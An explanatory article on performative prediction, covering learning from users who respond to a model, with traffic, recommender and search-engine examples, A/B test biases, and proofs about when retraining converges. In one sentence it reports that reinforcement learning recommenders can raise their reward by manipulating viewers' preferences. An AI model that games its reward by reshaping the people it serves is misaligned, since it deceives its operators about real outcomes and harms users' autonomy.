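# How learning from many self-interested users differs from single-agent learning

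## What single-agent learning assumes and what responding users change

Most machine learning theory concerns a single learner in a world that does not react to it. The learner collects data and fits a model, and the theory bounds the model's error on new cases. Many working systems violate the assumption that the world does not react, because their data come from people who see what the system does and have their own goals. Drivers change their route after reading a navigation app's forecast, and viewers click on a video because it is at the top of the page. Here, *learner* means a system, together with its operator, that fits a model or policy (a rule for choosing actions) to data. A *user* is a person or firm with its own goals whose behaviour the learner observes.

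Economists noticed this problem well before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the outcome it concerned. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) accepts that performative prediction is related to Goodhart's law but argues that the field does more than restate it, because it looks for algorithms that do well on the data their own models bring about. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations estimated under one economic policy can break down under another, because people adjust to the policy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*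 (2025) ties this argument, known as the Lucas critique, to the same problem. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, wrote of learners who study one another that "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned", and cited a proof by Foster and Young that in some games rational players cannot learn to predict each other.

### Two standard problems

In supervised learning the learner receives examples with known answers and produces a rule for new cases. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a university course as an example. Each past student has an average homework grade X between 0 and 100, and a label Y for whether the student passed the exam. The learner looks for a threshold grade above which it predicts a pass. A loss function ℓ(Y′, Y) puts a price on predicting Y′ when the truth is Y; the simplest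 one charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The average loss of a rule h on the n examples at hand is its empirical loss,

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ),

and its expected loss on a fresh example is its *risk*,

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)].

The learner aims for low risk but can compute only the empirical loss. To link the two, it assumes that old and new examples are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution p(X, Y). Under this assumption, the chance that at least one of M candidate rules has a risk at least ε above its empirical loss is at most M·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of old examples. With 2,000 past students and the 101 whole-number thresholds, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is under 0.5%.

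The multi-armed bandit, a problem with a name borrowed from slot machines, adds a choice of actions. One example from Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, is a news site. In each of T rounds a visitor arrives, the learner picks one of K headlines (the "arms"), and it sees whether the visitor clicks. It never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on something else. Each arm a pays a random reward from a fixed distribution with an unknown mean μ(a). The learner therefore has to divide its rounds between exploring, which means showing headlines it is unsure about, and exploiting, which means showing the one that has done best so far. Slivkins measures the cost of ignorance as

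R(T) = μ*·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and aₜ the arm that the learner picked in round t. Seldin also gives a form for losses that need not follow any distribution: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single arm, judged in hindsight on the same record. The general name is *external regret*, the loss compared with the best fixed choice, holding the observed user behaviour fixed.

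Good algorithms keep this number small. UCB1, a standard one, gives each arm an optimistic score and plays the arm with the highest. The score is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2N), where N counts the arm's past trials. The bonus is large for an arm with few trials, so the algorithm keeps returning to that arm until there is enough evidence about it. Seldin proves that each inferior arm adds at most 6 ln T / Δ plus a small constant to the expected regret, where Δ is the arm's shortfall in mean reward. Suppose one headline draws a click from 20% of visitors and another from 10%. After a million visitors, the bound is about 830 lost clicks, compared with 100,000 for a site that always showed the worse headline.

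These results rest on three conditions. The first is *exogenous data*, meaning that the distribution of the data does not depend on the model that the learner deploys. (A bandit learner influences which rewards it sees, but it cannot change the distribution behind an arm.) Seldin warns that the supervised guarantees do not apply where deployment creates feedback loops, as when an operator reroutes traffic because of a congestion forecast and so makes the forecast wrong. The second condition is that the learner controls the actions. When UCB1 selects headline 2, headline 2 appears on the page. The third is that the reward signal measures what the designer wants, or comes close.

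### What users change

A hypothetical road network shows how each condition fails. Every morning 1,000 drivers travel between two towns. The main road always takes 30 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes plus one more minute for every 20 drivers on it. Only 100 drivers have been using the side road, so its recorded travel time is 15 minutes. A navigation app fits a model to these records and predicts 15 minutes for the side road and 30 for the main road, which is correct for current traffic. If the app shows this forecast to all 1,000 drivers and they all take the side road, the trip takes an hour.

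The model was statistically sound, but its guarantee covered mornings with 100 drivers on the side road, and its release changed how many drivers went there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner class traffic forecasts as potentially self-negating, because a prediction of light traffic attracts cars. Video recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. This case is harder to notice, since the measured error stays low. Ordinary recommender designs don't model either effect. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that common architectures treat viewers' tastes and the available content as fixed, although recommendations can change those tastes and give creators reasons to make different content. The formal repair replaces the single fixed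 distribution with a distribution map, which gives the data that would follow from each possible model.

**Strategic behaviour.** Drivers pick their own roads, for their own reasons. Three terms from game theory describe what they do:

- A *best response* is the action that gives a user the most, given what the learner and the other users do. With 100 drivers on the side road it is the side road; with 1,000 it is the main road.
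- A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which every user is already playing a best response. Here 400 drivers take the side road, 600 take the main road, and everyone needs 30 minutes.
- A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when a leader commits first, choosing the commitment that serves it best once the others have best responded.

The app's operator might prefer a different split. Average travel time is lowest, at 28 minutes, when 200 drivers take the side road (20 minutes each) and 800 take the main road. The app can compute this split but cannot impose it, since any of the 800 would save ten minutes by ignoring the advice. A city able to charge a toll that drivers value at ten minutes could hold the side road at 200 drivers, and would then be a Stackelberg leader. An app that can only recommend has less control. Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning to Recommend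 in Unknown Games*, with route guidance among their examples. The platform they consider neither controls users' actions nor sees how much users value each outcome. They note that a recommendation that suits a user considered alone may lose its appeal once that user anticipates what the others will do.

Self-interested users also explore too little. Suppose a third road opens that always takes 20 minutes, but drivers expect it to take 35. Each driver sensibly stays on a 30-minute route, so nobody tries the new road and drivers never learn that they are wrong. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes a simpler case with two actions whose rewards are unknown but constant: if the first turns out better than people expect the second to be, every later user takes the first. UCB1 would have sent a few cars down the new road, but a platform can only recommend actions and cannot force anyone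 to follow, as *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) notes. According to *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019), purely greedy choice has regret that grows in proportion to T in the worst case, while a bandit algorithm that controls the arms has regret that grows as ln T.

**Loss of control over rewards.** A textbook bandit algorithm observes its reward directly, but a navigation app has to infer how many minutes a driver saved from positions, ratings and accident reports, which users can falsify. Residents of Takoma Park, Maryland, filed false reports after Waze began to send traffic through their streets. One posted false accidents and speed traps every rush hour for two weeks before Waze blocked him (Lake Tahoe News, 2016). The Daily Herald described neighbours who filed the same false report together to make it more credible. Waze answered that the next ten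 drivers to pass would report that the accident was not there, and that it can tell whether a person who files a report is moving. These checks help where many honest users pass the same spot, but they protect much less against false opinions, which passers-by cannot check. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models recommender users who deliberately misstate their ratings to benefit others.

The signal can also stop serving its purpose even when users are honest. Dean and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system optimises rewards over a sequence of actions, can raise its score by unintentionally manipulating viewers' preferences. The recorded reward then rises because the viewer has changed, which the designer did not intend. More data does not necessarily help. In the model of *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (2017), naive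 scores computed from user feedback never settle on an item's true quality, and regret again grows in proportion to time.

| Feature | Assumption it breaks | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from users' responses | Exogenous data | Low loss on past data implies low loss after deployment |
| Strategic behaviour | The learner picks the actions | Regret grows only like ln T, because the algorithm explores every arm enough |
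| Loss of control over rewards | The reward signal measures what the designer wants | Low regret on recorded rewards implies good outcomes |

Even when an algorithm achieves low external regret, that regret may no longer measure what the operator wants to know, because the formula changes the recommendation but holds fixed the traffic that the recommendation caused. Suppose that drivers obey the app, which sends all 1,000 of them down the side road on odd days and down the main road on even days, and that their drives average 45 minutes. Against the observed traffic, always recommending the side road scores 60 minutes on odd days and about 10 on even days, when the side road was empty, for an average of 35. But if the app actually recommended the side road every day, the drive would take an hour every day.

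### Problems that only look similar

Ordinary distribution shift also breaks the fixed-distribution assumption, but its causes lie outside the learner. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) compares the two cases. A classifier of car pictures gets worse as the cars on the road change, whereas a recommender system itself changes how people use the app, because they start to react to its suggestions. Retraining on new data fixes the classifier, at least for a while, because its predictions don't affect how cars are designed. Retraining the recommender may shift its data again. A prediction influences its surroundings only if someone sees it or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that all predictions about people do so. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani made this distinction in the 1950s by separating private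 predictions from public ones.

Adversarial learning also drops the fixed distribution, but it assumes an opponent, so it can appeal to anyone who distrusts their users. Slivkins describes rewards that arrive as if from an adversary who "tries to fool the algorithm", and Seldin's example is a spammer who rewrites messages to get past the filter. Most users are not opponents of this kind. The residents of Takoma Park wanted fewer cars outside their houses and had no wish to see Waze fail. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) makes the milder assumption that the objectives of users and learners may be misaligned. Under that assumption they can still share many interests, as when drivers and the app both benefit from short journeys.

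A learner that prepares for an adversary gives up help that self-interested users can provide. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* finds that when users differ in taste and their feedback is unbiased, they try enough of the items on their own to bring regret back down to logarithmic growth. The adversarial guarantee may also not cover users who react to what the learner does. The version that Seldin proves, for example, assumes that the adversary fixes all the losses before play begins.

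How hard it is to learn from a large population in which everybody watches everybody else depends on what the learner does. *Learning from Collective Behavior*, by Kearns and Wortman, considers a learner that only observes N people for T steps. At each step, every person chooses an action by a private, possibly random rule that depends on what the population did just before. In the paper's restaurant example, a diner follows the crowd with probability 1 − α, picking restaurants in proportion to last week's popularity, and otherwise follows personal taste. In a simulation with 100 people, 10 options and α = 0.01, the population swung from near-consensus on one option to near-consensus on another and showed no sign of settling in 1,000 steps.

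Predicting such a crowd still reduces to standard supervised learning, provided that the individual rules can be learned from independent examples. The learner watches one run, picks a moment at random, and records the state of the population and what diner i did next. Repeating this with fresh runs gives independent examples from the same distribution. The learner uses them to estimate each diner's rule closely enough to be wrong with probability at most ε/(NT). A run contains N × T individual choices, so the chance of even one wrong prediction is at most ε. If every prediction is right, the simulated run matches the real one at every step. When the rules are random, the estimates must be more accurate, with error on the order of (ε/(NT))², and the argument requires a subtler comparison between distributions of runs. Small errors do not compound, and the resources needed grow only polynomially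 with the size of the crowd.

The result requires detailed data about each run. Kearns and Wortman show that if the learner sees only the start and end of each run, the problem can become computationally intractable, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The result also requires that the learner not influence the diners, which is where this case differs from the road network. Standard theory still applies to a large group of diners who imitate each other, because their rules respond only to other diners and never to the learner. Once the learner publishes a weekly list of the restaurants it expects to be full, the diners' rules have a new input, and all of the learner's examples come from diners who had never seen the list.

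## Testing whether users respond to the learner

Whether diners would change their plans because of a published list is an empirical question. If they all ignored the list, the old data would still be usable. An operator can work through five questions to find out what kind of problem it has.

1. Does the data change when the model changes? Falling accuracy after a launch does not settle this, because seasons, prices and tastes also change. The operator needs a comparison, over the same period, between users who get the new model and similar users who do not.

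2. Do users act on beliefs about how the model works? People may click a link because it is at the top of the page, or because of what they expect the system to do with the click. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who shape their feeds according to "folk theories" of the algorithm. Some TikTok users, for example, follow accounts and share posts to counter the suppression of marginalised identities in other people's feeds. The best evidence is a change in behaviour when only the explanation of the system changes. Surveys can support it if they separate motives, as the questionnaire in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* does by asking about attempts to influence one's own recommendations and, separately, other people's.

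3. Who chooses the actions? The operator can randomise its recommendations and compare them with what users did. If 70 of 100 drivers take the side road when the app recommends it, and 40 of 100 do so when it does not, the advice changes about 30 decisions in 100. A bandit algorithm assumes that it changes all of them.

4. Who produces the reward or feedback? The operator should list every signal that enters training, note who can alter it, and check it against a measure that users cannot alter, such as a traffic sensor in the road. Silence needs checking too. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) sets out an audit of TikTok that first signals interest in a topic, by watching matching videos to the end and skipping the rest, and then signals disinterest to see whether the feed responds. TikTok's "Not Interested" button sits in the share menu or behind a long press, so a lack of complaints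 may only mean that few people have found it.

5. Do users' outcomes depend on one another? The operator can vary the share of users who get the new model and watch those who do not get it. If their results move with that share, outcomes are linked. A provisional answer is necessary before any other test, because it determines whether to randomise by person, by town or by country.

### Keeping some users on the old model

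The simplest test holds back a random group. Suppose that an online university shows its students a forecast of whether they will pass the exam. On past data, a new forecasting model is wrong for 10% of students. After a term in use it is wrong for 18%. A random group of students has continued to see the old model's forecasts, and the university has also run the new model on this group without showing anyone the results. There it is wrong for 12%. The increase then splits in two:

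18% − 10% = (12% − 10%) + (18% − 12%).

The first bracket, 2 points, is drift, perhaps because the exam was harder for everybody this year. The second, 6 points, is response. Some students who saw a forecast of failure worked harder and passed. The university must score the same model in both groups, because comparing the new model's error with the old model's would mix differences in model quality with the students' reaction.

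Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the response term as Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)), where θ is the new model, φ the old one, and D(·) the distribution map. They call this mechanism steering and contrast it with learning, which means fitting the data as they stand. The term is negative when predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, if students who saw a forecast of failure gave up, the error might be 9% among students who saw the new forecasts and 12% in the held-back group.

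Group size also matters. With 1,000 students in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 3 points either way. With only 100 students held back, it is nearly 7 points, so the university could not rule out that there was no response.

A held-back group is hard to justify in some fields. *When Predictions Shape Reality* raises serious ethical concerns about using one in medicine, where it may mean withholding care that the model would have triggered. An operator without such a group can look for the effect of predictions in its own records if it stored each prediction with the person's features and outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a test of this kind on Wisconsin's early warning system for high school dropout. If the system works, its warnings should help prevent the dropouts they predict.

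It is hard to measure how a deterministic model's predictions affect students, because students with the same features always receive the same prediction. When the prediction also varies smoothly with the features, its effect cannot be separated from the effect of the features using the records alone. Randomising some predictions solves this. Coarse outputs can help too, because two nearly identical students may fall on either side of a cut-off and receive different labels.

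Held-back groups fail when users affect each other. On the road network described earlier, suppose the app shows its 15-minute forecast for the side road to 900 of the 1,000 drivers, and they all go there. Of the 100 drivers who see no forecast, the usual 10 also take the side road. Everyone on it then takes about 55 minutes, so the forecast is wrong by 40 minutes in both groups. The test would attribute the whole error to drift, although it was caused entirely by drivers responding to the forecast. Withholding the forecast from a separate town with its own roads would give the right answer.

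### When both groups train the same model

Ordinary A/B tests, which assign users at random to an old or a new version and compare averages, can go wrong in a similar way even if the users never meet, because both versions train on data from all of them. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how this happens when the new version is a recommender that promotes recent content. Users in the treatment group watch more of it, and their clicks go into a shared pool that the control algorithm also trains on. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

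A made-up example shows how large the error can be. An old recommender gets 20 clicks per user per week before any benefit from fresh training data. A new one gets 19 because it uses some of its slots for untested videos, which produce useful data. If everybody used the new recommender, its data would add 5 clicks per user, compared with 2 if everybody used the old one.

| | New recommender | Old recommender | Difference |
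|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one recommender | 19 + 5 = 24 | 20 + 2 = 22 | +2 |
| A/B test with half the users each and pooled data | 19 + 3.5 = 22.5 | 20 + 3.5 = 23.5 | −1 |

The test favours the old recommender even though the new one would do better. In the simplest version of Brennan and colleagues' model, data help both algorithms equally, so the test measures only the direct difference between them and misses the whole effect of the data. If the new version led users to click in misleading ways, the pooled data would get worse for both groups, so the difference between them would not show that harm either.

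Several designs reduce the problem, each at a price.

| Design | How it separates the two versions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each model trains only on its own users | Less data per model, which may hurt one model more than the other |
| Clusters | Whole groups of similar users, such as countries, get the same version | Less precise; data still leak between groups with shared interests |
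| Separate users and items | Each version also gets its own share of the content | Less data and less to recommend |
| Alternating periods | Everyone gets the same version, which changes from one period to the next | Effects carry over between periods |
| Weighted training | Each model discounts examples that its own version would rarely have produced | The operator must estimate how likely each version was to produce each example |

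The last design comes from *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023), which starts from the observation that the distribution of the pooled data matches neither version. Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items to compare the ordinary test with the first three designs. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often users took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. All three alternatives reduced the error in the comparison. In the main setting, separating both users and items helped most and clusters helped least, but clusters had the advantage of not creating a new error in the opposite direction by leaving the models with too little data.

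One test on a large working recommender promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. People in the untreated countries also watched more of this content, and the increase was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of treated countries, as would be expected if data leaked between countries. But this comparison is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short of rigorous causal evidence.

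A test can also mislead if it ends too soon. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform's campaign to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

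Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. It had underestimated how much some viewers liked celebrity videos, so it seldom showed them any and collected too little data to correct the error. Once it had trained on the clicks from the campaign, it showed these viewers more celebrity videos. The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but the explanation is less certain, since viewers could also have acquired a habit that outlasted the campaign. Luo and colleagues support their explanation with changes in what the feeds contained afterwards. A more direct test would be to stop updating the recommender for some of the treated users and check whether their use still stayed high.

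### Changing what users believe

None of these tests shows whether users respond to the content or to their idea of the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to isolate the second effect. A listener who considers only the present song has no reason to care how the algorithm learns or whether it will recommend anything later, while a forward-looking listener cares about both. Changing what listeners believe about either should therefore change their behaviour only if some of them look ahead.

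The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding participants with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random. With a real recommender, people who behaved differently would have heard different songs, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of belief from the effect of the music.

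The experiment varied two beliefs independently. In the *incentive* condition, half of the participants read that the system would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that it would learn what the general population likes. The *information* condition came before the second session, when one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third group received no explanation.

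Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who believed that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract reports a 1.9-fold difference, but these means give 1.8. The group given no explanation fell between the two, about 3 uses from each. The incentive of personal recommendations had an effect of similar size. Participants who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls.

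Some results did not match the predictions. The explanations made no clear difference to average listening time, and there was only weak evidence that they changed how much listening time varied between songs (p = 0.06). The incentive also did not strengthen the effect of the explanations, although one would expect it to if people with more at stake paid closer attention to how the algorithm learns. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants who expected recommendations relied on their existing belief that explicit feedback counts most.

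One concern is experimenter demand, meaning that people may have pressed "like" more often because the instructions mentioned it and they wanted to be helpful. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, each participant saw only one version of the incentive, which changed what people did even though it did not say which actions the algorithm used. Second, the explanation about listening time reduced likes without mentioning them. Third, younger participants relied more on quick skips and older ones on likes and clicks, a difference that a shared wish to please would not obviously produce.

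The first reply is the strongest, but demand effects may still explain part of the increase in likes among participants who had just read that likes mattered. The incentive result has a different weakness, because the two descriptions also presented the study differently, and people may put more effort into testing a music discovery tool than into a survey of public taste.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life. About 47% of the answers clearly described such behaviour, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, by a band they loved, to hear more of the genre. Others reported using private browsing or separate accounts. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage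 points, and because the question suggested examples.

The study shows that beliefs about an algorithm can change behaviour while the recommendations stay the same. It does not show how often this happens on deployed systems. Real platforms seldom tell users what they measure, so people have to work it out over months, and many may get it wrong. Music also has lower stakes than news or job platforms. No model was trained on the participants' clicks, so the experiment cannot show how much such behaviour would damage a recommender, or whether it would help it by making tastes clearer.

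### Changing the rule and measuring the shift

The third kind of test changes the deployed rule itself and records what users do, as a field experiment in Kenya did with rules that people could try to satisfy (the section on changing features describes it). The size of the shift has a formal measure. *Performative power* is the most that a learner can change its users' data, on average, by choosing among a given set of actions:

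P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of users, F is the set of actions under consideration, z(u) is the data of user u under the current rule, and z_f(u) is the data that the same user would produce under action f. The function dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are. For each possible change to the rule, the formula averages this distance over all users. It then takes the largest average, or the limit that the averages approach if no average is the largest.

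Nobody can observe the same user under two rules at once, but a randomised test of a single action gives a lower bound on how much users respond. The full response may be larger because another action might show a bigger effect, and because individual changes can cancel out in group averages. For example, if a new ranking leads 10 users in 100 to start clicking on an item and 10 others to stop, the click rate stays the same although 20% of users have changed their behaviour. The bound assumes that users don't affect one another, because otherwise a test on a few users would not predict the effect on all of them.

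Outsiders can seldom run such tests. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the large social platforms as walled gardens, so researchers have to rely on surveys, simplified laboratory versions and simulations. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran experiments on online search without access to the search engine, using a browser extension that rearranged the results page on the user's own computer before it appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random between the original page and several altered ones. Some altered pages swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and early feedback gave no sign that users noticed.

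Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Almost all were on Google. The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks (the paper's introduction gives 42%). When it moved down two places, it lost 27 points. The loss was larger when the page also showed advertisements and shopping boxes. On pages that normally carried a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when it was one place down and the page showed these elements than when it was in its usual place on a page without them.

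Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wanted to know how much traffic Google could divert from rival shopping services, the subject of a European antitrust case that led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017. In their example, a hypothetical rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while it ranks in the top two. They assume it would lose an average of 0.8 × 66% of this top-two traffic, where the 0.8 allows for a weaker effect in second place. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic.

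The clicks that a search engine learns from depend heavily on how it ranks results, which clearly answers the first diagnostic question. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so click data tend to confirm the ranking that produced them. The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers approached participants personally and the Bing results rest on roughly 600 searches. The design also required changes too small for users to notice, so it could not measure how people would respond once they realised that a search engine was ranking badly, for example by scrolling further or switching to a competitor.

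Performative power also indicates when the rest of the diagnosis matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under regularity conditions on the loss, it limits how much a learner can gain by accounting for users' responses rather than fitting current data. A learner with almost no power can therefore safely ignore those responses. Even a large response may be harmless, so an operator also has to consider its consequences.

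*When Predictions Shape Reality* offers a matrix for this. Its *strength* axis is how much deployment changes the data, and its *impact* axis is how serious the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast matters enormously to society but has negligible impact in this sense, because it does not alter the hurricane.

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershocks | Retail demand | One-time market exploit |
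| Medium strength | Personal music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Bail decisions |
| High strength | Characters in a game | Surge pricing | Credit scoring |

When users respond weakly and the impact is low or medium, the recommendation is ordinary monitoring. When the response is medium or strong but the impact is low, automated methods that account for users' responses are enough. When the impact is high, the recommendation is human governance and possibly a redesign, however weak the response. Under this scheme, a 6-point response like the one at the online university could be left to automatic retraining in a music app, but not in a bail system.

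The matrix is a rough guide, and its levels are a matter of judgement, as the paper concedes. The written definitions of its three zones also do not cover medium impact combined with medium or high strength, a combination that includes online shops, surge pricing and probably many other commercial systems.

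## Choosing between a stable model and the best model after users respond

When deploying a model changes the data, the usual remedy is to retrain it, but each new model can change the data again, so the process may never settle. Even if it does, another model might have a lower loss once users respond to it. Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1950s, with a single forecast in place of a model.

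### Public forecasts that come true

Morgenstern had concluded that publishing an economic forecast makes it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and the social scientist Herbert Simon, in a separate paper that year, replied that a forecast can change what people do and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices, while Simon considered elections, where a forecast may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

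Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at ŷ = 1 it cannot be above it. If R is continuous (has no jumps), R(ŷ) must therefore equal ŷ at some point on the scale. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by noting that nobody can draw an unbroken pencil line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal.

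On the road network described earlier, suppose 1,000 − 20f drivers take the side road when the forecast for it is f minutes. The trip then takes 60 − f minutes. A forecast of 15 minutes leads to a 45-minute trip, but a forecast of 30 minutes is accurate.

The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief produces a different R. If R is not continuous, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose every driver takes the side road when the forecast is 30 minutes or less, and nobody does when it is longer. The trip then takes an hour after a forecast of 30 minutes or less and ten minutes after a longer one, so every forecast is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the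 predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

A learner that does not know R can publish a forecast f, see how long the trip takes, and publish that time as its next forecast. When the trip takes 60 − f minutes, this fails because a forecast of 15 leads to one of 45, which leads back to 15. If drivers respond half as strongly, so that the trip takes 45 − f/2 minutes, the forecasts go 15, 37.5, 26.25, 31.9 and approach 30.

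### The distribution map and its two targets

In the paper that founded the field of performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended this idea from one published number to models that make a separate prediction for each person. Their main tool is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the data distribution under model θ. They assume that the map stays fixed, so a model produces the same distribution whatever the learner deployed before.

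The map has *sensitivity* ε if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means similar models lead to similar data. When ε = 0, the data distribution does not depend on the model.

Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on distribution D. A *stable model* θ_PS has the lowest risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

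Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every θ.

The *performative optimum* θ_PO has the lowest risk when each model is measured on its own data:

Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

The *performative risk* of θ is Risk(θ, D(θ)). The model that minimizes it is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the learner as leader, and its performative risk is never higher than a stable model's.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two can differ. At the online university, let x be +1 for the half of the students with better homework grades and −1 for the other half, and let y be 1 if a student passes the exam. The model forecasts a pass with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the effect of grades alone and ε is the strength of the students' response to the forecast. Forecasts are self-fulfilling because high ones encourage students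 and low ones discourage them. Take μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and squared loss.

The university begins with θ = 0, so it tells every student they have a 50% chance of passing, but 70% of the high-grade group and 30% of the low-grade group pass. The best-fitting model matches the observed pass rates, so retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ.

| θ | Forecast (high / low grades) | Actual pass rate (high / low grades) | Performative risk |
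|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 70% / 30% | 75% / 25% | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 76.3% / 23.8% | 0.181 |
| 0.2625 | 76.3% / 23.8% | 76.6% / 23.4% | 0.179 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% / 23.3% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.179 |
| 0.4 (optimum) | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.170 |

Retraining moves θ toward μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267, where forecasts match pass rates. The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. At this optimum, forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points in both groups, but the loss is lower than the stable model's.

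### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues give three conditions under which retraining settles:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, so its graph curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and has a single clear minimum.
- The loss is β-smooth in the data: when a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
- The sensitivity ε is below γ/β.

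There is then exactly one stable model, and after k rounds of retraining

‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data of θ, and G(φ) the one that it produces from the data of φ. On the data of φ, the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there. Replacing φ's data with θ's moves the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, which changes the slope by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Strong convexity also means that the slope at a distance d from a minimum is at least γd. Since G(θ) is the minimum on the data of θ, it follows that γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − φ‖, or

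‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two models brings them closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining therefore has exactly one fixed point, the stable model. Setting φ = θ_PS and repeating the step gives the theorem.

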